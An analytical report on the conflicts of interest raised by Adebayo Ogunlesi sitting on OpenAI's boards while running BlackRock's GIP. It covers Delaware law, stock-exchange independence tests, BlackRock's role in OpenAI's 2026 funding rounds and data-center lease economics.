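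Signal, a conglomerate, owned just over half of a company called UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who were also Signal executives used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. They concluded that buying the shares at any price up to $24 each would be a good investment. Signal paid $21, and UOP's outside directors never saw the study. The extra $3 would have given UOP's other shareholders more than $17 million while lowering Signal's expected return only from 15.7 to 15.5 percent. The court held that there was "no dilution" of a director's duty for someone who sits on two boards. It indicated that the two men could have avoided the problem by leaving the talks to independent negotiators or by abstaining completely.

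The harm in that case came from information, which is also the hardest part of Ogunlesi's position. Even if he declines to vote on a lease, he still knows what OpenAI's managers have told the board about how urgently they need capacity and how much they would pay for it.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature rewrote section 144 of the state's corporation law, which covers deals in which a director has an interest. The statute now protects such a deal if disinterested directors approve it in good faith, without gross negligence and with knowledge of the material facts; if disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote; or if it is fair to the company and its stockholders. Meeting any one of these conditions shields the director from damages and keeps a court from undoing the deal because of the director's interest.

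A disinterested director is not a party to the deal and has no material interest in it, nor a material relationship with anyone who does. The chief executive of the firm that manages the landlord would almost certainly fail this test. Section 144 requires the approving directors to know about his interest and any part he played in starting or negotiating the deal, but it does not require him to leave the room.

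Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, directors of a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI Group must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated mission. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgment, so a director with a stake in the outcome loses that protection. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, and stockholders generally need at least 2 percent of the shares to do so. The mission also gives directors more reasons to accept a high rent. They might argue that a building with a cleaner power supply serves humanity better than a cheaper one.

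The Foundation has no stockholders. The Delaware attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identified as "all of humanity". Federal tax law penalizes charity insiders who take excessive benefits, and it extends the penalty to companies in which insiders hold more than 35 percent. Ogunlesi owns 1.16 percent of BlackRock, so inflated rent paid to a GIP company would probably fall outside that rule unless the benefit reached him personally.

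The same 35 percent threshold limits what US charities must disclose on Form 990, their annual public return. The form covers whether a charity has a written conflict policy, how many of its directors are independent, and what business it has done with insiders. An ordinary lease from a GIP-owned company would probably not have to appear on it. Returns for years before 2025 predate Ogunlesi's service. Even a complete 2025 return would be better evidence that a policy exists than that anyone followed it in a particular case.

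### How OpenAI could handle a lease from GIP

Suppose a company owned by a GIP fund offers OpenAI a data center for $600 million a year over 15 years, or $9 billion in total.

Ogunlesi would first disclose his interest. OpenAI's directors already know where he works, but they would also need to know whether he has carried interest in that fund and whether he was involved in the offer. He would then recuse himself from the discussion and the vote. OpenAI should also stop sending him papers on the subject, because a landlord would benefit from knowing the most OpenAI is willing to pay.

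Ideally, Ogunlesi would also stay out of the negotiation at GIP. That is difficult because he runs the firm, and whoever took over the negotiation would still report to him. GIP also owes loyalty to its clients under the federal law on investment advisers, and they might reasonably ask why the firm's most experienced dealmaker was not helping to get them the best rent.

Eight directors of the Group would remain, and they would have to check their own ties to BlackRock, particularly Robin Vince, whose bank, BNY, sells services to asset managers. Approving the lease would take five votes if all eight were disinterested, or four of seven if Vince also withdrew.

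A careful board would also compare the rent with other offers, although the law does not require a separate finding of fairness after a valid vote. If another landlord asked for $570 million a year for the same capacity, the GIP lease would cost $450 million more over its term, and the Foundation, through its 26 percent stake, would bear about $7.8 million of the difference each year. The directors might still choose GIP if its building would open a year earlier, and they should record that reason.

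If Ogunlesi had concealed his carried interest, the directors' vote would no longer protect the lease. Unless stockholders had approved it, its defenders would have to show that he had dealt fairly with OpenAI and that the terms were comparable to those an unrelated party would have offered.

This procedure works when someone recognizes a conflict and brings the deal to the board. But OpenAI's managers may sign some contracts without a board vote. OpenAI may also rent from a cloud company that rents from a GIP-owned landlord, and OpenAI's directors might not learn that GIP owns the landlord.

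Recusal is least useful for the biggest decision, which is how much compute to buy. OpenAI's $600 billion spending target helps data center owners, whoever wins the contracts. Ogunlesi could recuse himself from every GIP deal and still vote on the target. If he stayed out of that discussion too, OpenAI would lose the advice it appointed him to give.

### Stock-exchange tests of independence

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq use numerical tests to decide when business ties disqualify a director from being considered independent. These tests do not bind OpenAI until it lists its shares, but they are a useful comparison because they are more precise than the California agreement.

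Under Section 303A.02 of the NYSE's listing manual, a director who is an employee of another company is not independent if payments between the two companies for property or services in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2 percent of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. BlackRock's revenue was $24.2 billion in 2025, so its business with OpenAI would have to exceed $484 million in a year before the test disqualified Ogunlesi. The limit rises with BlackRock's revenue, and would have been $408 million on 2024 revenue of $20.4 billion.

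Nasdaq's Rule 5605 sets the payment limit at $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. If BlackRock is the recipient, the limit is $1.21 billion.

| Invented transaction in one year | NYSE limit: $484 million | Nasdaq limit: $1.21 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays BlackRock $600 million for services | Over the limit | Under the limit |
| OpenAI pays $600 million in rent to a company owned by a GIP fund | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
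| BlackRock funds buy $5 billion of new OpenAI shares | Does not disqualify him by itself | Does not count |

The rent probably does not count because it goes to the portfolio company, not to BlackRock. An investment fund normally records a company it owns as an asset at its estimated value and does not add the company's sales to its own revenue or its manager's. BlackRock earns a fee from the fund, not from OpenAI. If the fund had $4 billion in the data center and paid 1.5 percent a year, the fee would be $60 million, well below both limits.

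Nasdaq's independence test excludes payments that arise solely from investments in the company's securities, such as share purchases. The NYSE does not consider even a large shareholding, by itself, a bar to a director's independence, because its main concern is independence from management. That makes sense for most companies, since a big shareholder usually wants managers supervised closely, but it is less reassuring when the shareholder might also become the company's landlord.

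Nasdaq's test applies to partners, controlling shareholders and executive officers of the other organization, and BlackRock describes Ogunlesi as an employee "but not an executive officer". He does run GIP, however, so OpenAI might have to apply the test to GIP's revenue instead. If that were $2 billion, a figure invented for the example, the limit would fall to $100 million. Whether Ogunlesi passes could therefore depend on which part of BlackRock sent the invoice.

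Both exchanges also require the board to judge whether a director who passes the numerical test has any other relationship that undermines their independence. Boards can be generous in this judgment. For example, BlackRock counts Amin Nasser, chief executive of the oil company Aramco, as independent, though Aramco announced an $11 billion deal in August 2025 to lease gas facilities to investors led by GIP funds and lease them back.

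If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably qualify as a "controlled company" because the Foundation appoints its directors. Both exchanges exempt such companies from having a majority of independent directors, but the promise to the attorneys general would still require one. Under Section 144, if a listed company's board finds a director independent under exchange rules, he gets a strong presumption of being disinterested in deals to which he is not personally a party. A challenger would need substantial, specific facts to overcome that presumption. Ogunlesi's job at GIP would be one such fact in a dispute over a GIP lease, but a challenger might have difficulty proving a less direct interest.

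A commentary in Fortune (2026) called on the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. The commentary was mostly about the Foundation's power over the business. A full account of directors' outside interests would be just as useful to a buyer of the shares.

### Whether overlapping boards weaken oversight

Critics have objected to the shared membership since the reorganization. LAist quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a charity, on its "bazillion conflicts of interest". Not For Private Gain argued that even directors acting in good faith would struggle to keep their two roles apart. If they became loyal mainly to the business, the power of OpenAI's charity to dismiss the Group's directors would mean little, because they would have to dismiss themselves.

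Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the charity ever imposing its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. However, Kolter chairs the committee and was then the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board. His testimony shows that the charity can restrain the business, but it also supports the critics' view that separate directors are valuable.

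OpenAI argues that the two boards should work together. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its nonprofit directors had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and both states. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described the result as the AI industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance. OpenAI wants its mission and commercial success to advance together, and says the boards share members "to avoid fragmented governance". It has some reason to fear division, since its directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days after staff and investors revolted.

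Taylor also values directors with business experience. When two bank executives joined the board in July 2026, he predicted in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that their experience would be "invaluable". The same reasoning applies to Ogunlesi, because a board that approves huge commitments to data centers needs someone who can judge whether a lease is good.

The critics have the better argument on financial conflicts. Every director who would vote on a GIP lease for the Group also sits on the Foundation's board, so the Foundation offers almost no independent review. The two Foundation directors who could provide it, Kolter and Christiano, specialize in AI, not infrastructure finance.

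OpenAI could also get Ogunlesi's expertise without giving him a vote. It already lets Kolter and Christiano observe the Group's meetings, and it could hire an adviser who doesn't sell data centers. But an observer or adviser would not owe the company the full duties of a director, so OpenAI would have less recourse if the advice served someone else's interests. Observers would also still hear confidential information.

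### Evidence of recusal

The California agreement, OpenAI's description of its boards and BlackRock's proxy statement do not mention Ogunlesi recusing himself. He may have done so without these documents showing it, since boards usually record recusals in their minutes, which private companies rarely publish.

Christiano's recusal note covered only his government post, and the OpenAI Foundation added no such note for the two bankers, although both run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI does not seem to routinely announce recusals for commercial ties, so its silence about Ogunlesi is not evidence that he takes part in decisions about BlackRock.

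Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe in its first annual report on its mission how directors manage their dual loyalties, including specific conflicts and what the directors decided. A stockholder of the Group with a proper purpose can also ask to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, including board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires. Ogunlesi's answers and the minutes of a meeting about a BlackRock deal would show what he told the other directors and whether he stayed for the vote.

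## What the deal record shows about money between BlackRock and OpenAI

In 2026 Ogunlesi's two companies did at least one deal with each other. On March 31, twenty days after the interview, OpenAI closed a funding round in which funds managed by BlackRock bought shares. In October the companies were in talks about another investment, but it is not clear whether BlackRock made it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's value before the new money | BlackRock's known part |
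|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon commit $110 billion | $730 billion | None |
| March 11 | Ogunlesi interviews Altman | | Co-host of the summit |
| March 24 | Bloomberg reports that about $10 billion more is coming | | Unknown |
| March 31 | The round closes at $122 billion | $730 billion | Its funds invest an undisclosed amount |
| October 5 | OpenAI seeks $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | In talks |
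| October 25 | OpenAI cuts its price | $1.25 trillion | Unknown |
| November 6 | The first $11 billion arrives | $1.25 trillion | Not among the investors named in the press |
| December 2 | The round is still open | $1.25 trillion | Unknown |

### The March round

OpenAI was still selling shares in its funding round when Altman addressed BlackRock's guests. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had announced commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, and the company expected "additional financial investors" to join them. Ogunlesi asked Altman about the size of the round on stage, in front of people who manage large pools of money.

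Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) named five firms that would jointly lead the rest of the fundraising, including the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. The deal was due to close the following week. When it did, OpenAI (2026) listed "affiliated funds of BlackRock" in a group of 19 institutions below the lead investors. So the money came mostly from BlackRock's clients, but OpenAI did not say which funds took part or how much each investor put in.

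The published totals show that BlackRock's funds invested less than $9 billion in OpenAI. Of the $122 billion, $110 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and more than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through banks. The rest came from the other 25 investors OpenAI named, an average of under $360 million each, though BlackRock's funds may have paid much more or much less. If they paid $1 billion, they got about 0.12 percent of OpenAI, for less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the money BlackRock manages.

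OpenAI put its value at $852 billion including the $122 billion of new money, which implies $730 billion before the investment, the same figure as in February. BlackRock's clients therefore bought at a price OpenAI had announced twelve days before the interview, and nothing said on stage can have lowered it. A well-placed director could still have helped his firm in other ways, such as by getting its funds more shares than they would otherwise have received. There is no public evidence that Ogunlesi did so.

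The timing is weak evidence that the interview led to the investment. Large institutions usually take weeks to examine a private company before they buy its shares, so BlackRock's funds may well have been considering the investment before March 11. Most of the other investors joined without having an executive on OpenAI's board, which suggests that BlackRock's funds had reason to invest without a special connection. Ogunlesi and Altman also already met as directors, so they didn't need a conference to influence each other. If a personal tie contributed to BlackRock's investment, the board seat is a more likely cause than the half-hour interview.

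The sequence does show that the conflict of interest described earlier involved an actual transaction. By the end of March, Ogunlesi was a director of OpenAI, which was selling shares, and a senior executive of BlackRock, whose funds were buying them.

### The fall round

Much of the money in the March round was only promised. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. By October OpenAI had put off going public until 2027 at the earliest, so it could not expect a listing to release that money soon. It went back to private investors instead.

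BlackRock had a bigger role in the October talks than in March, when its funds were one name in a long list. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that BlackRock and a group of funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were to anchor the round, supplying a large early share of the money. MGX was discussing a contribution of up to $10 billion from the UAE group. OpenAI and BlackRock declined to comment.

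A lead investor normally negotiates the price with the company, and the other investors accept the result. OpenAI had no lead investor, set the price itself and presented $1.4 trillion as fixed. This made OpenAI's own view of its value more important, because nobody outside the company was responsible for testing the price on the buyers' behalf. Ogunlesi sat on OpenAI's board while his employer was deciding whether its clients should pay that price.

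A lower price shifts value from existing shareholders to new ones. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, the buyers get about 1.41 percent of the company. At $1.25 trillion they get about 1.57 percent, a difference worth roughly $2 billion at the lower price. Ogunlesi should want the higher price as a director of OpenAI, as long as enough investors will pay it, but as an executive of BlackRock he should want the lower one for any client who is buying.

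But some of BlackRock's clients already owned shares. A new price of $1.4 trillion would have raised the paper value of their March purchase by as much as 64 percent and let BlackRock report better results for their funds. MGX, the University of California, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, which were the other possible investors Stanciuc named, had also invested in March and stood to gain in the same way. Existing owners are less likely to question a high price, so BlackRock's interests partly matched OpenAI's.

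By October 25 OpenAI had cut the valuation for its funding round to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and the investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, put the money raised at $11 billion and the new target at $20 billion. It attributed the shortfall to investors' growing caution and a sell-off in technology shares. OpenAI planned to ask wealthy individuals and family offices, the firms that manage rich families' money, for the rest.

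According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on television that the higher price came from a media report and never from the company. She also said that OpenAI's business had grown 70 percent in a quarter, and called the new price almost 50 percent above March's. That comparison is fair because the March price of $852 billion included the money raised in that round, while the new price excludes the money from the next one. A BlackRock fund that bought in March would have had a paper gain of up to 47 percent, or somewhat less if OpenAI had issued other shares in the meantime.

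### Whether BlackRock invested in November

The press has named several investors in this round, but not BlackRock. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) identified SoftBank and MGX. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, said Coatue and T. Rowe Price took part in the first payment. It listed SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and a UAE group among the round's other investors.

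These lists came from anonymous sources and are probably incomplete. In March the public learned of BlackRock's investment from OpenAI's list at the close, and in November the company declined to comment. BlackRock's funds may have bought a modest amount without anyone mentioning it. They are less likely to have anchored the first $11 billion, because reporters had named BlackRock as a possible anchor a month earlier and would have had good reason to name it again. Nobody has reported why BlackRock would have held back, but it may have found the price too high, wanted less stock after the sell-off, or been waiting for the second part of the round.

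The round had not closed by early December. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC report on November 12 that put the total at $15 billion. Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on December 2 that OpenAI had extended the round at the same price. If both reports are right, OpenAI was still looking for up to $5 billion, and BlackRock could still join.

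If BlackRock did stay out, that would be modest evidence that a board seat does not commit the firm's clients to pay whatever OpenAI asks. It would not show that Ogunlesi kept out of the decision, because a director who knew something discouraging about the company might also lead the firm to refuse, which would be a different problem.

### Five channels between the companies

BlackRock's clients can make money from OpenAI's growth in several ways, and BlackRock earns a different fee from each. Treating them all as "BlackRock's stake" would hide the differences that matter for Ogunlesi's incentives.

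| Channel | Who gains if it goes well | How BlackRock normally earns money | Known link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares | Clients of the funds that own them | A yearly fee, sometimes a share of profits | Purchase in March, amount undisclosed |
| GIP's infrastructure funds | Pension funds, insurers and other clients | A yearly fee and a share of profits | No direct contract established |
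| AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) | The partners and the clients who invest through them | Fees on the clients' money it manages | Two partners, Microsoft and Nvidia, supply OpenAI |
| Loans | Clients of BlackRock's credit and bond funds | A yearly fee, sometimes a share of profits | No direct loan established |
| Index funds | Savers who own the funds | A very small yearly fee | Shares in OpenAI's listed suppliers |

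When BlackRock's funds buy OpenAI shares, OpenAI gets cash and the funds' clients carry the risk. If the funds paid $1 billion in March and charge 1 percent a year, BlackRock collects $10 million annually, or 0.04 percent of its 2025 revenue. As a 1.16 percent shareholder in BlackRock, Ogunlesi would have a portion of that fee worth about $116,000 before costs and tax, a tiny amount compared with the value of his shares. A share of profits could add more if OpenAI's value kept rising, but these funds may not charge one, and he may have no claim on it.

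The infrastructure funds matter more to Ogunlesi because he holds carried interest in some of them. A GIP lease would therefore deserve closer attention from OpenAI's other directors than the March investment, even though the investment made the news.

Loans create a third kind of financial interest. A lender is repaid with interest but gets nothing extra if the borrower becomes enormously successful, so it generally prefers a cautious borrower. OpenAI disclosed in March that it had a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, from which it had not yet borrowed. It named 11 banks behind the line, including JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Goldman Sachs. BlackRock is not one of them, which is unsurprising because companies usually get such credit lines from banks. But BlackRock manages large bond funds, and in 2025 it bought HPS, a firm that lends clients' money directly to companies. Either business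 could lend to a cloud company or a landlord that is building for OpenAI, and the loan would not appear in any list of OpenAI's own lenders.

BlackRock's clients probably have more exposure to OpenAI through the index funds than through the March purchase. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganization, and the new shares issued in March would have reduced that to about 23 percent if Microsoft bought few of them. BlackRock's funds typically hold around 7 percent of a large American company. If they hold that much of Microsoft, their clients indirectly own about 1.6 percent of OpenAI, worth some $20 billion at the November price. That is more than twice the most BlackRock's funds could have spent on shares in March.

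Yet the $20 billion is weaker evidence about the dual role than a much smaller direct investment would be. An index fund has to own Microsoft because Microsoft is in the index, whoever sits on OpenAI's board. The fees are also small. At 0.05 percent a year, $20 billion brings in $10 million, the same as $1 billion in a private fund that charges 1 percent. Every other large index manager has a similar exposure. Clients also own other companies whose sales depend on OpenAI, such as Nvidia, Oracle and Broadcom, which gives BlackRock a general interest in the AI boom continuing. Ehsan noted in November that Nvidia's shares had fallen 21 percent in a month. A fall that large in a company of Nvidia's size probably reduces BlackRock's fee income more than any one OpenAI investment increases it.

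### Whether OpenAI buys anything from a GIP company

A lease or power contract would connect OpenAI directly with the funds that Ogunlesi runs, and GIP has companies that could sign one. In 2022, GIP and the investment firm KKR bought CyrusOne, a data-center company, for about $15 billion including debt. In October 2025, AIP, MGX and GIP announced that they would buy another, Aligned Data Centers, at a valuation of about $40 billion. GIP also co-owns Clearway, which builds wind, solar and battery projects in the United States.

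None of these companies appears among the infrastructure partners that OpenAI named when it closed the March round. For cloud computing, it listed Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Google Cloud. For data centers, it listed Oracle, SoftBank and SBE, an energy and data-center developer. OpenAI would have had some reason to name a major direct supplier owned by GIP, so the list is weak evidence against a large direct contract. It does not rule one out, because OpenAI had no duty to name every supplier.

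An indirect connection is harder to rule out. Companies such as Aligned and CyrusOne often rent whole buildings to cloud providers, which fill them with chips and sell the computing capacity. If Microsoft rented a building from Aligned and used part of it to run ChatGPT, OpenAI would pay Microsoft, Microsoft would pay Aligned, and some of the money would reach the clients of GIP and AIP, even though OpenAI and Aligned had no contract with each other. Payments for electricity are at least as indirect, because a generator like Clearway generally sells to a utility or a large corporate buyer, and OpenAI may pay for its power as part of a bill for compute.

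It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI is a customer of any GIP company, directly or through a cloud provider. Landlords and tenants commonly keep leases confidential. The best sources would be OpenAI's prospectus, once it publishes one, and the documents that data-center owners give to bond investors, which often describe the main tenants.

The question takes a slightly different form with AIP, whose partners include two of OpenAI's most important suppliers, Microsoft and Nvidia. BlackRock, GIP, MGX and Microsoft launched the group in September 2024, aiming to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, to finance up to $100 billion of data centers and power supply. Nvidia joined later. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, sells it compute and invests alongside Ogunlesi's firm in buildings that Microsoft itself might rent. When OpenAI decides how much capacity to buy from Microsoft,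 Ogunlesi has no direct interest in the contract, but Microsoft is a business partner of GIP.

### MGX as shareholder and landlord

MGX has the most overlapping positions of any investor discussed here. It helped lead OpenAI's March round and took part again in November. It is also a partner in AIP and a buyer of Aligned. According to Stanciuc, it raised close to $50 billion in 2026 and owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's main rivals. One of its founding partners, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, is building the Stargate campus in the UAE that Ogunlesi asked Altman about on stage.

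An investor that owns part of both a tenant and its landlord is unaffected by the rent only if it owns the same share of each. Suppose, using invented percentages, that MGX owned 1 percent of OpenAI and 25 percent of a data center, and OpenAI agreed to pay an extra $10 million a year in rent. MGX would lose $100,000 through its OpenAI shares and gain $2.5 million through the data center. An investor in both will usually gain from higher rent, because it is easier to own a quarter of a data center than a quarter of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The same arithmetic applies to BlackRock's clients, except that many of them own only one of the two assets.

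MGX, the UAE group, has no known seat on OpenAI's board, so it can pursue its own gain much more freely than a director can. It matters to Ogunlesi as a partner because GIP needs its money for AIP's purchases. OpenAI also needed MGX's money in March and again in the fall. A director in his position would have reason to avoid offending MGX when OpenAI's board considered what price it should pay, even if no BlackRock fund were buying shares. Rules that cover only payments between OpenAI and a director's employer would miss this. The relationship may be harmless, since most experienced investors have done business with one another, and there is no evidence that it affected either round.

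### BlackRock's interest in OpenAI's rivals

BlackRock's clients have also invested in OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic listed funds affiliated with BlackRock among the investors in its $13 billion round, announced in September 2025. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, named BlackRock as an investor in its $6 billion round of December 2024. xAI and Nvidia joined AIP in March 2025, two months after Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board. The sizes of these stakes are as little known as the size of the one in OpenAI.

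Holding stakes in rival developers is ordinary diversification for an asset manager. A client who owns a little of each leading developer doesn't have to guess which will win, and BlackRock collects fees whichever does. Several other investors in OpenAI's March round, including Coatue and Fidelity, have also invested in Anthropic. BlackRock's stakes in OpenAI's rivals weaken the common suspicion that it would use its influence to promote OpenAI over everyone else.

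They are more awkward for a director, who is supposed to want OpenAI to succeed. If OpenAI could reserve most of the data-center capacity coming onto the market in one region, partly to keep it from Anthropic, the plan might be good for OpenAI but would be bad for BlackRock's clients who own Anthropic shares. It could help or hurt GIP, depending on whether the resulting rents were higher than those two competing tenants would have offered. Ogunlesi would know about the plan from OpenAI's board papers, and the same facts would be useful to the people at BlackRock who decide whether to buy more Anthropic stock.

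Large asset managers normally have rules to keep such information from passing between teams, and the people who choose BlackRock's technology investments may never speak to Ogunlesi about OpenAI. That separation is a little harder to assume because he sits on BlackRock's Global Executive Committee, which oversees the whole firm.

The overlap with Anthropic is likely to grow whatever Ogunlesi does. Ehsan reported in early November that Anthropic planned to list on Nasdaq that month, with some investors valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. BlackRock's index funds have to buy a company of that size once it enters the main stock indexes, and the same would apply to OpenAI after its own listing. BlackRock's clients would then be among the largest outside shareholders of both companies, while Ogunlesi, a senior BlackRock executive, would sit only on OpenAI's board.

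## What data-center contracts show about how AI sales become investors' returns

OpenAI's shareholders make money if the company becomes more valuable, while the owner of a data center full of OpenAI's computers collects rent even in years when OpenAI loses money, as long as the tenant keeps paying. GIP's clients mostly want this kind of steady income, which ultimately has to come from people who buy tokens.

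In October 2025, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery asked Altman who would pay for roughly a trillion dollars of infrastructure deals. "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it," Altman replied in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Thompson pointed out that OpenAI's partners would have to borrow in the meantime, and asked whether OpenAI was almost a guarantor, since its promise to buy would get them lower interest rates. Altman agreed and said OpenAI was working on more ways to help with the financing.

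### From tokens to rent in Abilene

The flagship Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is the best example of how AI sales become investors' returns, because several parties to the project have published some of their terms. The campus has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

| Who pays | Who receives it | What for | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | OpenAI | Subscriptions and tokens | Many can leave at short notice |
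| OpenAI | Oracle | Computing capacity at Abilene and other sites | More than $300 billion over five years |
| Oracle | The owners: Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Rent for the whole campus | 15 years |
| The owners | Lenders led by JPMorgan | Interest and repayment | Two loans, about $9.4 billion in total |
| | The owners | Whatever is left | About $5 billion of their own money at stake |

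Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, which relayed a Financial Times report, is the source for the lease and the owners' contribution. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* covers the first loan, and CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* covers the second. The two loans total $9.4 billion, though the Financial Times put them at $9.6 billion. On either figure, the owners borrowed nearly two-thirds of the cost of a $15 billion campus. One of the owners, the investment firm Blue Owl, has the role that a GIP fund would have in a similar deal, but GIP is not an owner here.

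Oracle was also planning to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site, more than two and a half times the cost of the campus. So most of what OpenAI pays Oracle for Abilene probably covers chips, which will be out of date long before the buildings are, and only a minor part goes to rent.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle lasts five years, according to *Oracle Denies Delays in OpenAI Data Center Construction*, but Oracle owes rent at Abilene for 15. Unless OpenAI renews, Oracle will have to find other customers for the remaining decade, and it has to pay the owners either way. In return for taking that risk, Oracle can charge OpenAI more than the building and chips cost it.

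Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it uses less. If a developer reserves $1 billion of compute a year and needs only $600 million, it still pays $1 billion. An ordinary lease has the same effect, since a tenant owes rent even on rooms it doesn't use.

The main exceptions are in the cancellation terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms, which the company had to publish before listing its shares. About $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts are non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can still end each of those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Another $218 billion is partly cancelable.

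OpenAI has not published the equivalent terms for most of its contracts, so it is unclear how much of its promised spending it could escape, and at what cost. This matters for Ogunlesi's dual role because OpenAI and a GIP fund would disagree about the length of a lease and the right to end it, as well as the rent. As the tenant, OpenAI would want a short lease that is easy to leave, while the fund, as landlord, would want a long one with no exit, which would also make it easier for the fund to borrow.

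### A worked example of the owner's share

All the figures in this example are invented, though the proportions resemble Abilene's. An infrastructure fund builds a $10 billion campus with $3 billion of equity from its clients and $7 billion of debt. The fund repays the debt, at 6.5 percent annual interest, in equal annual installments over 15 years. This debt service comes to about $744 million a year. The tenant pays $1.1 billion a year in net rent, which is rent after the owner's running costs.

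The fund's clients get the remaining $356 million, or about 12 percent a year on their $3 billion. Without borrowing, they would have put up all $10 billion and earned 11 percent. The debt raises their return only slightly but lets them build more than three times as much with the same money.

It also makes their income much more sensitive to the rent:

| Fall in net rent | Net rent ($ million) | Left after debt service ($ million) | Return on $3 billion | Coverage ratio |
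|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 356 | 11.9% | 1.48 |
| 10% | 990 | 246 | 8.2% | 1.33 |
| 25% | 825 | 81 | 2.7% | 1.11 |
| 32% | 748 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 660 | −84 | None | 0.89 |

If rent falls by 25 percent, the clients' income falls by 77 percent, because the lenders are still owed the full $744 million. Once rent has fallen by just over 32 percent, it no longer covers the debt service.

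The last column shows the debt service coverage ratio, the figure lenders watch most closely. It is the cash available to pay debt divided by the debt payments due that year, here $1.1 billion divided by $744 million, or 1.48. A ratio of 1 leaves no margin, and below 1 the owner has to add money or default. Loan agreements often bar an owner from taking money out when the ratio drops below a set level. If that level were 1.2, the clients would not get their $81 million in the third row until the rent recovered.

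Higher interest rates can also reduce the clients' return. Owners often build with a short construction loan and replace it with a longer one when the building is full. If the fund had to pay 8 percent on the new loan, debt service would rise to about $818 million and the clients' return would drop to 9.4 percent, even if the tenant never missed a payment.

Part of the 12 percent returns the clients' original $3 billion, so not all of it is profit. Their overall return would average about 8.2 percent a year if the campus were worthless after 15 years, and over 13 percent if they could sell it then for $5 billion, free of debt. The minimum return that clients receive before any carried interest is commonly around 8 percent. In this example, whether someone like Ogunlesi earns any carried interest depends largely on the data center's value in year 15.

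### What "utility" means to an infrastructure investor

Altman compared intelligence to electricity and water to describe how customers would buy it. His audience at the summit would also have thought about how utilities get paid, because utilities are among the steadiest investments.

In much of the United States, an electric utility is the only company allowed to deliver power in its territory. A state commission approves its rates, which are supposed to cover its reasonable costs and a fair return on its investment. In exchange, the utility must serve everyone in the territory who asks.

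| | Regulated electric utility | AI developer such as OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Have no other company to deliver their power | Can switch to Anthropic, Google or a free model |
| Prices | A commission approves them | Competition pushes them down |
| Service | Must connect everyone in its territory | May limit use or turn customers away |
| Fixed costs | Rates normally cover them | Owes them even if sales fall |

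The difference in the last row matters most to a lender. Suppose a utility needs $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. If its customers cut their use by a fifth, it can ask the commission to approve a price of 12.5 cents, which would bring in the same $1 billion. The commission may take a year to decide and may refuse part of the increase, but most customers have to pay whatever it approves. If OpenAI sold a fifth fewer tokens and raised its prices by a quarter, many customers would leave.

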